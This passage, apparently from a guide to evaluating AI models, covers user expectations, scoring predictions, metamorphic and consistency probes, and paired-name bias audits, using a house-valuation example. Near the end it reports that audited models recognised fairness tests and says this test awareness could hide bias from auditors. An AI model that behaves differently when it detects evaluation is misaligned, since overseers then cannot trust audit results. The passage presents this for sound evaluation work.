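Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, the family of methods that test designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. In its basic form, a score depends on

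ability − difficulty

and the method works backwards from many scores to find both. Kelly and colleagues applied it to the scores that people expected their partners to get, which revealed how able people thought those partners were. A version with a separate ability for each topic predicted the estimates better than a version with a single ability, so participants did notice strengths and weaknesses. However, they expected an AI system's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real correlations were similar. Even after 16 rounds, their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the overall average.

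This seems to conflict with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that seeing one answer usually doesn't change what people expect on an unrelated question. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, because a score out of 12 is stronger evidence than a single answer. People could ignore one lucky reply about art history and still conclude from a string of good scores that the machine is clever in general. An officer who has seen a hundred good estimates for town houses also has a long run of good results, and is likely to expect too much of the software on farmhouses.

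### An experiment in which difficulty mattered little

If people judge models by how hard tasks are for humans, a tool that fails at easy tasks should lose more users than one that fails equally often at hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, with 577 American adults and an AI tool that turned written instructions into diagrams. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and guessed each time whether it would succeed. It failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for half the participants and on the most complex for the others.

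Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and got to use the tool. Under this arrangement, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

More errors led to lower bids, which averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But the kind of error made little difference. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average and those who saw failures on hard ones bid $0.25, a gap that chance could easily produce.

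This result does not rule out projection. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be as large as three cents, about as much as two additional errors lowered bids. Bids also responded weakly to the number of errors, which makes a subtler influence hard to detect. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average earnings, would have bid $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25, depending on the rate. Actual bids fell by 6 cents across that range instead of 20, perhaps because participants had to write the instructions themselves and doubted their own skill. When Anthis and colleagues asked people directly what they expected from AI, before and after the task, failures on easy diagrams lowered expectations more than failures on hard ones.

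The experiments also gave people different evidence. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one result before revising their estimate, while Anthis and colleagues' saw ten, roughly in order of difficulty, and then a summary. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care not only whether a tool fails where they expected, but also how clearly they can see where it fails. A tool that fails on all the simplest diagrams is odd but easy to understand, and people similarly don't mind that a calculator is unlike a person. If this is right, people would judge a tool more harshly for scattered errors than for strange but regular ones. Anthis and colleagues propose testing that next.

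Two further explanations are possible. The diagrams may have varied too little in difficulty, since they had only three to seven boxes, while the mathematics problems ranged from ones everybody solved to ones that 92% of people failed. People may also have become used to AI's odd failures by 2026. In the group that saw five errors, participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after easy failures than after hard ones, while the others did not. Anthis and colleagues found this in an unplanned follow-up analysis, so it needs a fresh test.

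There is good evidence that how hard a question is for humans affects whether people expect a model to answer it correctly. The evidence that it also affects whether they use the model is mixed, and the effect probably depends on how much of the model's record they have seen. In both kinds of experiment, people judged how often a model fails more accurately than which questions it fails on.

### Treating agreement as accuracy

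Most of these participants could see how well the model had done. In practice users often cannot, and they may instead compare the model's answers with their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, studied this by asking people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. A pilot study had identified cases on which people felt confident and mostly gave the same answer. Participants worked through 20 of these with a model that agreed with the usual answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them. The researchers then used ten more cases to measure how readily participants followed the model.

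People who had no information about the model's accuracy relied on it more if it had agreed with them more often. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%. That figure then mostly determined how much people relied on the model, and past agreement no longer had an effect.

Agreement is a reasonable clue to a model's accuracy if the user is nearly always right when confident, but some of the confident answers in the pilot were wrong. Suppose a loan officer feels sure whether each of 20 houses will sell for more than $300,000, and gets 16 right. A model that makes all the same mistakes matches the officer's answers on all 20 houses but gets only 16 right. A perfect model matches the officer's answers on only 16. The officer will prefer the worse model, and will learn nothing from it because it never corrects the officer's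 mistakes. Lu and Yin warn of this danger and of the opposite one, that people will neglect a model that is strong where they are weak.

The effect seems to depend on people being confident in their own answers. *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2022) tested cases where people were unsure. Its 493 participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be rearrested, with advice from a model that matched their first answer on nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. The amount of agreement had virtually no effect on how often people's later predictions matched the model's. More agreement did make people more confident in their predictions, but only if they never learned the outcomes. Agreement on hard cases may make people more confident without any evidence that they are right.

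### Writing predictions down and scoring them

The simplest protection against these habits is to start a written record before the test. For each sold house, the officer writes down their own estimate of the price and the chance that the software will come within 10% of the sale price, and only then runs the software and looks up the sale. Recording their own answer first also seems to help people use advice. Fogliato and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on a model less often when they had to commit to a prediction before seeing the model's.

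The record should also state in advance what counts as a success, because testers may otherwise mark a model down for failing at a task it was not given. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), participants rated a simulated system meant to highlight every person near a railway line. Although the instructions explained that the system could not judge danger, where people stood in relation to the tracks influenced the ratings most. Danger matters when deciding whether to install such a system, but a tester who includes it in the score can no longer tell how well the system detects people. The bank can likewise record whether an estimate was within 10% and, in a separate column, what an error on that house would have cost.

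Once the results are in, the officer can score the predictions with the Brier score, which weather forecasters use. For each house it is

(predicted chance of success − result)²

where the result is 1 if the software was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower averages are better. Suppose the officer gives the software a 95% chance on 20 houses that look easy and 60% on 20 that look hard, and it gets 16 of each right. The officer's average score is about 0.19. Someone who had simply said 80% for every house, perhaps from an earlier batch of sales, would have scored 0.16. In this test, the officer's sense of which houses were difficult made the predictions worse.

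Forty houses are too few for a reliable comparison. If two of the failures had fallen on hard-looking houses instead of easy-looking ones, the officer would have scored just under 0.16, slightly better than the flat 80% prediction. The bank should keep adding houses until the comparison is stable. If the officer's predictions consistently beat the flat 80%, the bank has evidence that this officer knows where the software fails.

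The record should include successes as well as failures, even the dull ones. Suppose the software fails on 3 of 150 bungalows (2%) and 6 of 10 manor houses (60%). An officer relying on memory may recall only the three ridiculous estimates for bungalows and the four brilliant ones for manors, and conclude that the software is better at manors. The full record also shows who was right each time the officer and the software disagreed, which is a much better guide to the software's value than how often they agreed.

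The bank should keep recording the software's estimates even for kinds of house on which it has stopped using them. Otherwise, like the firm that never adopts a model, it will never see a reason to reconsider. The software can still price the farmhouses while an appraiser values them for the loan, and every farmhouse that later sells adds a known case.

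## Probing cases that have no known answer

The bank's record of estimates and sale prices grows only when houses sell, so the staff can't use it to check the model's estimate for the water mill. They can still compare that estimate with the model's answers to related questions and with anything that must be true of a sound valuation. Questions asked to learn how a model behaves are called probes.

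### Working outward from a house that has sold

It helps to start from a known case because the staff know the model's error there. Suppose an old stone house by a stream sold for $400,000 and the model estimated $392,000. The staff copy its description and change it into the mill's one step at a time. They enlarge the plot, add an orchard, add a workshop, and finally replace "stone house" with "converted water mill". If the estimates are $392,000, $405,000, $428,000, $441,000 and $610,000, the change of phrase added $169,000, more than a quarter of the final estimate.

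The jump does not prove a fault, because buyers may really pay that much extra for a mill. The staff can ask an appraiser whether they do. They can also look for sold houses that resemble the steps in between, such as an old house with an orchard, and measure the model's error on those too. A path without jumps is only mildly reassuring, because an error that grows by $10,000 at each step produces no jump.

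To learn what one input does, testers change it and leave everything else alone. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by incidental clues, such as a copyright tag that often appeared in horse photographs. Erasing the tag from a horse picture, or pasting it onto a picture of a car, would test whether the classifier relied on it, without any new photographs. Testers also look for bias this way, by changing only a person's name or sex. Meteorologists change one part of a weather model's input to see whether the forecast reacts as physics requires.

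Changing one input shows whether the model uses it and in which direction it moves the estimate, but not whether the size of the effect is right. If an extra bathroom adds $12,000 to the estimate, the bank would need sales data to check whether buyers pay that much. The test also misses effects that appear only when several inputs change together, and it can produce descriptions that match no real house, such as a cottage with five bathrooms and one bedroom.

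### Relations that the answers must obey

Nobody knows what the mill is worth, but with an extra 20 square metres of floor it should not be worth less. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. It has the form

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs and f gives the program's output. If the inputs stand in the first relation, the outputs must stand in the second. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives the example of squaring. A number and its negative have the same square, so a calculator that returns different results for 7.3 and −7.3 is faulty, even if the user has no idea what 7.3 squared is.

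Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is too hard to check directly. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way roads. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest, but two simpler checks can expose a faulty program. The shortest route back must have the same length, and if the route from A to B passes through C, the shortest distances from A to C and from C to B must add up to the total.

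Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a systematic way of testing language models, which they called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as coping with names or with words like "not", and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** use simple sentences with known answers.
- **Invariance tests** make a change that should leave the output as it was.
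- **Directional tests** make a change that should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way.

Invariance and directional tests can be used on cases with no known answer because they need no reference answers. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on commercial programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative. When they swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, the output of Google's program changed in 20.8% of cases. When they added a negative phrase such as "You are lame", its score became noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases. Microsoft's program failed these tests far less often, in 7.0% and 0.8% of cases, but the team behind it still found many previously unknown bugs in about five hours of using CheckList, the researchers' testing method.

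In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language software each spent two hours testing a model. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs worth fixing. Those who received the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had tools for generating test sentences found 6.2. Participants wrote only tests with known answers, so the results support working from a list but provide little evidence about tests without known answers.

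For those, better evidence comes from Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They collected 191 relations from earlier research and ran 36 of them about 560,000 times on GPT-4 and two other models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken. The models broke the relation in 18% of tests on average. The team had reference answers for the original questions, which makes it possible to work out how much a pass was worth:

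| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

About 37% of the original answers were wrong. The share was 34% (27 of 80) where the relation held and 48% (10 of 21) where it broke. A pass therefore hardly changed the odds that the answer was right. The exact shares are uncertain because the team marked many of the answers with an automatic similarity measure.

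Broken relations need checking too. Cho and colleagues inspected a sample of them by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. Many of the false alarms came from edits that changed more than they should have, such as a simulated misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a broken relation as a sign of a possible fault. The bank should also check whether its own relations always hold, since an extension that takes up a house's only parking space might well lower the price.

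Limiting cases, where an input is so extreme that the answer is obvious, are a useful source of relations. As the floor area shrinks towards zero, the estimate should approach the value of the land, and a lease with one day left should be worth almost nothing. Chen and colleagues similarly tested a search program on a list with a single entry. But a learned model may fail at an extreme that was absent from its training data and still price ordinary houses well. Such a failure is a reason not to use the model near that extreme, while a success there is little evidence of how well it prices the houses in between.

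### Asking again in other words

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question shows how much the answer varies by chance. Rewording it shows how much depends on the phrasing. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 correctly judged that a description of a man playing music left open whether he was performing for an audience. After a paraphrase, it concluded that he was. A user who sees two incompatible answers knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which.

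Agreement between repeated answers is much weaker evidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers that a model repeated, in substance, in all of 15 further attempts. They scored several ways of telling wrong answers from right ones on the same scale as the collapsed-lung model, where 0.5 is guesswork. A method based on disagreement between repeated answers scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated errors.

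Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more. The study did not include newer models, but if the pattern holds for them, repetition will catch a shrinking share of mistakes.

Asking a different model helps more. One model kept repeating the same wrong answer to some questions, and a larger model from another company repeated the error on only 9.6% of them. Comparing two models' answers can show the user where to check, but not which answer is right. House-price software normally returns the same figure for the same input, so the bank would learn nothing by repeating a question. The bank can still reword the listing or buy an estimate from a second vendor.

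### Looking at the most similar training examples

If the staff can find out which past sales the model treats as most similar to the mill, they can judge whether it has learned from any relevant sales. If the closest examples are three barns and a petrol station, little evidence supports the estimate, however precise it looks.

In *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs*, Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tested both this method and changes to a single input at MIT. Their model sorted single heartbeats from electrocardiogram recordings into a normal type and three irregular ones. It was 98.3% accurate overall but only about 70% on the two rarest types.

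The interface found similar examples by comparing the network's internal descriptions of heartbeats, each a list of 32 numbers. It retrieved the 50 training heartbeats with the closest numbers and displayed their shapes and labels. Users could also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen all or part of a heartbeat in an editor and see how the result changed.

Eleven physicians and three medical students thought aloud while using three versions of the interface. Each version presented 12 heartbeats, and the model was wrong about four of them. The researchers had the reference answers, but the participants did not. The comparison version gave a prediction with its probability and highlighted the parts of the recording that had most influenced the prediction.

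| Version | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts | 64% | 73% |
| Similar examples | 70% | 48% |
| Similar examples and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlighted version, seven participants leaned towards the right answer but then convinced themselves that the model's wrong one was correct. Seeing similar examples made participants more cautious about wrong predictions without making them reject more of the correct ones. They still accepted about half of the wrong predictions, and the editor brought no further improvement. The percentages for wrong predictions are based on only 56 judgements per version, and participants varied widely. Participants always used the editor last, so practice or tiredness may have affected its result.

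Ten participants used the editor to test ideas about the model. One thought the model had labelled a heartbeat "ventricular" because the beat was narrow, and predicted that stretching it would change the label to normal. When the output shifted towards normal, the participant became more confident in the ventricular label. Another participant, looking at a different heartbeat, said that ventricular beats should have a broad spike. The two participants may have meant different features, but if a user's expectation is mistaken, seeing the model meet it will make the user more confident in the mistake.

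Five participants could not explain the results of some of their edits, typically when a change that should have made a heartbeat look irregular moved it towards normal. The model had been trained on few examples of the rare types. These participants then relied on it less, which was sensible given its poor accuracy on those types.

### Checking the model's stated confidence

Many models attach a probability or a range to their answers. Before using the mill's range, the staff should check how often the model's ranges contain the sale price in known cases. If the software claims 90%, but the ranges contain the price for 164 of 200 sold houses, the actual rate in that test is 82%. The staff can then widen the ranges until they cover 90% of known prices, preferably for each kind of house separately. Applying this correction to the mill again assumes that the mill resembles the known cases.

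A user can ask a chatbot how likely its answer is to be true. Tan and colleagues tested a version of this in which the model judged its own answer. It scored between 0.67 and 0.85 on errors that varied between attempts, but only between 0.53 and 0.75 on repeated errors. Stated confidence is therefore less helpful for catching repeated errors, which asking the question again also misses.

### Negative controls and the search for life

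The changed file number described earlier was one negative control. For a model that detects something, a negative control is a case with nothing to detect. These controls matter most when no positive case will ever have a known answer.

Astrobiologists have that problem. They have trained models to separate living from non-living material in samples from Earth, with accuracy approaching 98%, and want to use them on samples from other worlds. *Artificial Intelligence is Easily Fooled in the Search for Life* (Gough, July 2026) reports on an experiment that tested how easily a model of this general kind produces false positives.

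In the original study, *Can AI Detect Life?*, Gupta and Adami (2026) replaced chemistry with nine-letter computer programs, some of which can copy themselves. Earlier research had tested all 5.43 trillion possible strings and found 36,171 that replicate, so the right answer is known for every string. Gupta and Adami trained a classifier on replicators and an equal number of random non-replicators, and it labelled 99.97% of unseen strings correctly.

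They then tried to fool the classifier. Starting from some string, they changed one letter at random, kept the change if it raised the classifier's confidence that the string was a replicator, and repeated this up to 300 times. In all 1,560 runs, the classifier's confidence reached about 100%, but none of the final strings was a real replicator. Most of the other kinds of classifier they tried were almost as easy to fool.

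The result exaggerates the danger of a detector being fooled by chance, because rocks on Mars aren't selected to fool it. When Gupta and Adami accepted every random change instead of selecting the ones that raised confidence, the highest confidence in a run averaged only 19% to 29%.

More worryingly, the classifier accepted 2 of the 3,618 random non-replicators in the ordinary test. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 3 billion of all possible strings, or roughly 80,000 for every real replicator. Two errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even at a tenth of that rate, false alarms would outnumber replicators by thousands to one. This problem was hard to see in the test because half of the strings were replicators. Gupta and Adami acknowledge that chemical measurements differ from letter strings and that their experiment can only suggest a weakness in real instruments.

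### A short session with the house-price model

The bank might combine several of these probes in an afternoon. Suppose it has 200 houses waiting for a valuation: 150 ordinary town houses, 49 farmhouses and the mill. Before starting, the staff write down three requirements. Extra floor area must not lower an estimate. Rewriting a listing without changing its facts must not move the estimate by more than 2%. A description of an impossible house must produce a warning or an unusually wide range.

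They begin with a typical farmhouse and change only its floor area.

| Floor area | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 180 m² | $420,000 |
| 200 m² | $436,000 |
| 220 m² | $447,000 |
| 240 m² | $452,000 |
| 260 m² | $441,000 |
| 280 m² | $425,000 |

The estimate falls once the farmhouse passes 240 m². The staff find the same drop for eight of ten other farmhouses but for none of the town houses they try. Perhaps the few large farmhouses in the training data were in poor repair. Even without knowing the cause, the bank can stop using the model for farmhouses above 220 m², which leaves a small safety margin.

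Next they reword some listings. When "Stone barn converted into a home in 1998" becomes "home created in 1998 from a stone barn", the estimate drops 12%, from $380,000 to $334,000. The estimates for six of the ten converted buildings on the list, including the mill, change by more than 2%. None of the estimates for 20 town houses changes that much, although the failure rate for town houses could still be as high as 14%. The staff consider leaving the listing text blank, but that would in effect be a different model, which would need its own test on known cases. Instead, they take all converted buildings off the list.

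Finally, they describe a house of 60 m² with 14 bathrooms, built in 2090. The software returns $295,000, with a range of $280,000 to $310,000 and no warning. That range is as narrow as the one for an ordinary bungalow, so a narrow range doesn't show that the model was trained on similar houses. The bank adds its own check, which rejects any house with a feature outside the limits of the sales it tested.

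| Probe | New limit on use | Houses left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | 200 |
| More floor area | No farmhouses above 220 m² | 188 |
| Reworded listing | No converted buildings | 178 |
| Impossible house | No feature outside the tested limits | 173 |

Each failure removes some houses, but successes don't add any. The staff can also use failures to choose which known cases to test next. If the model accurately prices a good number of sold farmhouses between 220 and 260 m², the bank can relax that limit.

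### Letting a program look for failures

The staff in this session chose their probes by hand. Since 2025, researchers have increasingly automated the choice with programs that use each answer to choose the next question. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI assistants that answer questions about a meeting transcript. The questions had no prewritten answers, but a judge could check each reply against the transcript.

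Their program groups questions by the skill they demand, such as remembering who said what or putting events in order. It has to balance returning to skills that have already produced failures against trying neglected ones. For each skill it computes

average reward + √(ln N / k)

where N is the number of questions so far and k is the number that tested this skill. The reward is 1 for a failure and half that for a near miss. After 100 questions, a skill tested 25 times with an average reward of 0.20 scores 0.63. A skill tested only four times, without a single failure, scores 1.07, so the program has reason to try it again before giving up on it.

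In a comparison across transcripts, 7.1% of the program's questions exposed a failure, compared with 2.9% of randomly chosen ones. Another language model judged the answers. It saw only the transcript, the question and the answer, so the search could not influence its judgment. On a separate set of answers, 85% of the failures it reported were real, and it found 81% of the real failures. The search depends on this model's accuracy because a mistaken judgment misdirects the next questions.

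*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by using only questions whose answers its system can verify. The search alternates between new topics and small variations on a question the model has already failed. It also pairs failures with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly, to find where the failures stop. The bank looked for the same kind of boundary when it increased the farmhouse's floor area. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a program that learned by trial and error to ask difficult questions about images exposed 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative.

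The share of failures in such a search, like the share among the most suspicious messages, does not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. This applies to the 65% of questions that GPT-4o-mini failed in one of Huang and colleagues' searches. Some failures are also flukes, because a search that keeps the most extreme results also keeps some that were extreme only by chance. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which looks for faults in models that predict the consequences of actions, therefore finishes the search before testing each failure again under new random conditions and on similar inputs.

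### Consistent but wrong

The main objection to probing is that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. Software that overvalues every house by 30% could pass all three of the bank's probes.

More consistent models may not be more accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts by asking each model to produce something and then judge or use its own work. For example, a model might have to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then solve it. The more consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors, even after adjustment for the models' scores on standard tests. Ten models are a small sample, and the link does not show that consistency causes mistakes, but it is a strong reason not to use consistency as a substitute for accuracy.

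The objection applies only to probes that the model passes. If its estimate falls when a house is made larger, that is a fault whatever the true price. For houses where the model passes, the best way to answer the objection is to follow a random sample until their sale prices are known. The bank draws 40 of the 173 remaining houses at random, records the model's estimates with their dates, and compares them with the sale prices as the houses sell, adjusting for any change in the market since the estimates were made.

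Waiting for complaints would take less work but would miss most errors. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that 79% of the failures were invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. When they replaced the original replies with those of newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible.

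Some answers arrive late or never. Suppose that after ten months 30 of the 40 houses have sold, and the model was within 10% of the sale price on 28 of them, or 93%. The ten unsold houses may be the ones it overvalued. Its accuracy on all 40 could be anywhere from 70%, if it was wrong about all ten, to 95%, if it was right about all ten. The bank can have the ten houses appraised at $500 each, or $5,000 in total, and replace most of that uncertainty with an expert's opinion. The mill is no longer among the 173, so this sample can't justify using the model's estimate for it.

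## Finding bias with paired questions

Software that passes all three of the bank's probes could still value a house lower because of who owns it. Most people would call that bias, but the word has another meaning in statistics, and the two kinds of bias need different tests.

In statistics, a model is biased if its errors tend to go in one direction. The software that overvalued the bank's appraised homes by $8,000 on average was biased in this sense, and so is a weather model that regularly underestimates strong storms. Measuring this bias requires known cases, because the errors are calculated by comparing the model's answers with reference answers.

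In law and everyday speech, bias usually means an unjustified difference in treatment between groups. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a difference between groups in a setting where group membership should not affect the outcome. A tester can look for bias without knowing the correct answer. Nobody knows what an unsold house will sell for, but if a model's estimate changes when only the owner's name changes from Greg to Jamal, at least one estimate is wrong.

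A model can have either bias without the other. If it overvalues every house by 5%, whoever the owner is, it has only the first. If it adds $10,000 for one group's names and subtracts $10,000 for another's, its average error could be zero.

The tester has to decide beforehand which differences in the model's answers would be unjustified. An owner's name doesn't affect what a house is worth. But a patient's sex can affect the likely causes of abdominal pain, so a different answer there would not by itself be evidence of bias.

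### How to run the test

A paired question consists of two inputs that are identical except for one feature. Testing for bias this way takes five steps:

1. Choose a feature that should not affect the answer, and write down why.
2. Take realistic inputs and make two versions of each, changing only that feature. If the feature is a name, use many names for each group, so that one odd name cannot decide the result.
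3. Randomise the order in which the model gets the versions.
4. If the model's answers vary by chance, ask each question several times, and include some pairs whose two versions are exactly the same.
5. Count the pairs in which the answer changed, separately for each direction.

Order matters most when a model compares several candidates at once. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five language models and found that candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking on average. This effect was at least comparable to any effect of race measured in the audit.

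The identical pairs show how often the answer changes when the question doesn't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeats of the same prompt. A tester who counted every changed answer as bias would include this noise. Random changes should go each way about equally often, which is why step 5 keeps the two directions separate.

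Holding everything else fixed is easy to get wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran part of their audit with reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to do worse by 0.32. But the groups had received different applications, and the gap shrank to 0.01 when the applications were the same.

### Two hundred houses with the owners' names changed

Suppose the listings the bank enters include the owner's name. The staff take 200 listings and make two versions of each, one with a name common among White Americans and one with a name common among Black Americans. The model gives both versions the same estimate for 176 houses. For 18, the estimate is lower with the name common among Black Americans, and for 6 it is lower with the name common among White Americans.

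The exact McNemar test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 24 pairs that changed. If the names made no systematic difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is then

p = 2 × [C(24,18) + C(24,19) + … + C(24,24)] / 2²⁴ = 2 × 190,051 / 16,777,216 ≈ 0.02

where C(24,k) is the number of ways to pick k pairs out of 24. The 2 at the front is there because the split could have been this uneven in either direction. A result like this would turn up about once in 44 tests of software that treated the two groups alike, so it is fairly good evidence that the names matter. With very few changed pairs the test cannot detect anything. If only five estimates had changed, all in the same direction, p would still be 0.06.

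The bank should add a negative control by swapping names within one group. If replacing Greg with Brad also changes about one estimate in eight, the software is reacting to names in general, which is a different fault from bias between groups.

A gap with a low p-value can still be small. Here the model's estimate was lower with one group's names for 9% of houses and lower with the other group's names for 3%. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 11. The size of each drop matters too. A drop of $500 on a $300,000 house will hardly ever change a loan, but a drop of $30,000 cuts the most the owner can borrow by $24,000 if the bank lends up to 80% of a house's value.

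### What recent audits have found

Economists developed this method by sending employers made-up job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated it with 14 language models, which had to answer yes or no when asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates. In each pair, one candidate had a distinctively White name and the other had a distinctively Black name.

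The oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, answered yes only for the White candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only for the Black candidate in 443. The gap is 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier experiment found among large American employers. None of the 13 models released since significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women over men.

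A very large test can also make a tiny gap look important. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by only 0.37 points, yet this was statistically significant at the usual 5% level until Gao and colleagues corrected for having tested 14 models.

A model may favour one group on one question and another group on the next. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The two studies used partly different models, so they don't prove that any single model favours women for interviews but estimates lower salaries for them. They do show that finding no bias in one decision is poor evidence that a model will be unbiased in another.

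Even studies of the same model can disagree about its biases. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of how the same version of ChatGPT screened résumés. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation.

Vohra and Ravikiran's audit is the closest to the bank's problem, since it covered lending as well as hiring and emergency medicine. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. They found no group difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of comparisons.

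Young and Matthews also found little evidence of bias in medicine. They gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, short cases of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or signaled through the name. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the results ruled out a one-point gap on a ten-point scale in every comparison of estimated pain. The results for opioid prescriptions were less precise, and an earlier part of the study, with four models, could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The share of responses that gave the same White male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models and settings, so a hospital's choice of software would affect that decision far more than any racial or sex difference the audit detected.

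Other medical audits have found large differences. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models recommended a mental health assessment roughly six to seven times as often for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients as for others with the same symptoms. They also recommended urgent care more often for cases labelled as Black or homeless. Omar's team tested many more identities and a wider range of decisions, so the null result for pain does not show that models are unbiased in emergency care generally.

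### Objections to changing a name

As Keita and colleagues note, a name can suggest education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a lower estimate for Jamal's house might reflect an assumption about income rather than race. The cause makes little difference to the bank, because none of those things should affect the price of the house, but it matters to anyone who wants to explain the gap or predict where else it will appear.

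Different signals of the same identity can produce different results. Tonneau and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversation or a plain statement. Names mostly produced little or no difference between Black and White users, but dialect and plain statements often produced differences. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favoured Black users and others favoured White users. An audit that changes only names therefore supports conclusions only about names. If the bank's listings also contain owners' descriptions of their homes, the staff should test dialect too.

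Realistic pairs are also hard to write, because real applications reveal identity through clubs, pronouns and word choice as well as names. Keita and colleagues included all of these, but their female versions used adjectives such as "empathetic" where the male ones used words such as "decisive", so the wording could have caused the salary gap. They ran a further test on 300 résumés with the same wording in both versions. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. Running both kinds of test answers the objection well, though it doubles the work.

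Some features cannot be changed alone. Moving a house to another neighbourhood legitimately changes its price, so a paired question cannot show whether the model treats one neighbourhood unfairly. The bank would have to go back to known cases and compare the model's average error in each neighbourhood.

Finally, the test awareness described earlier could hide bias from an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names, the models declared a tie every time. When asked what such requests were for, they called them fairness tests in 89% of cases. The models may have declared ties because they recognised the test, but identical qualifications may have been reason enough, since they also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood.

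The team disguised the test. Each request contained four applicants of different quality, and across many requests every group's names appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models' responses then included an unprompted mention of a fairness test only 2% of the time, and the team still detected no racial gap. To check that this method could find bias, the team added artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

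Prompts without realistic context can also hide bias. Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included such context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The bank should run its pairs through the same forms and instructions that the loan officers use.

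### Leading questions and agreeable answers

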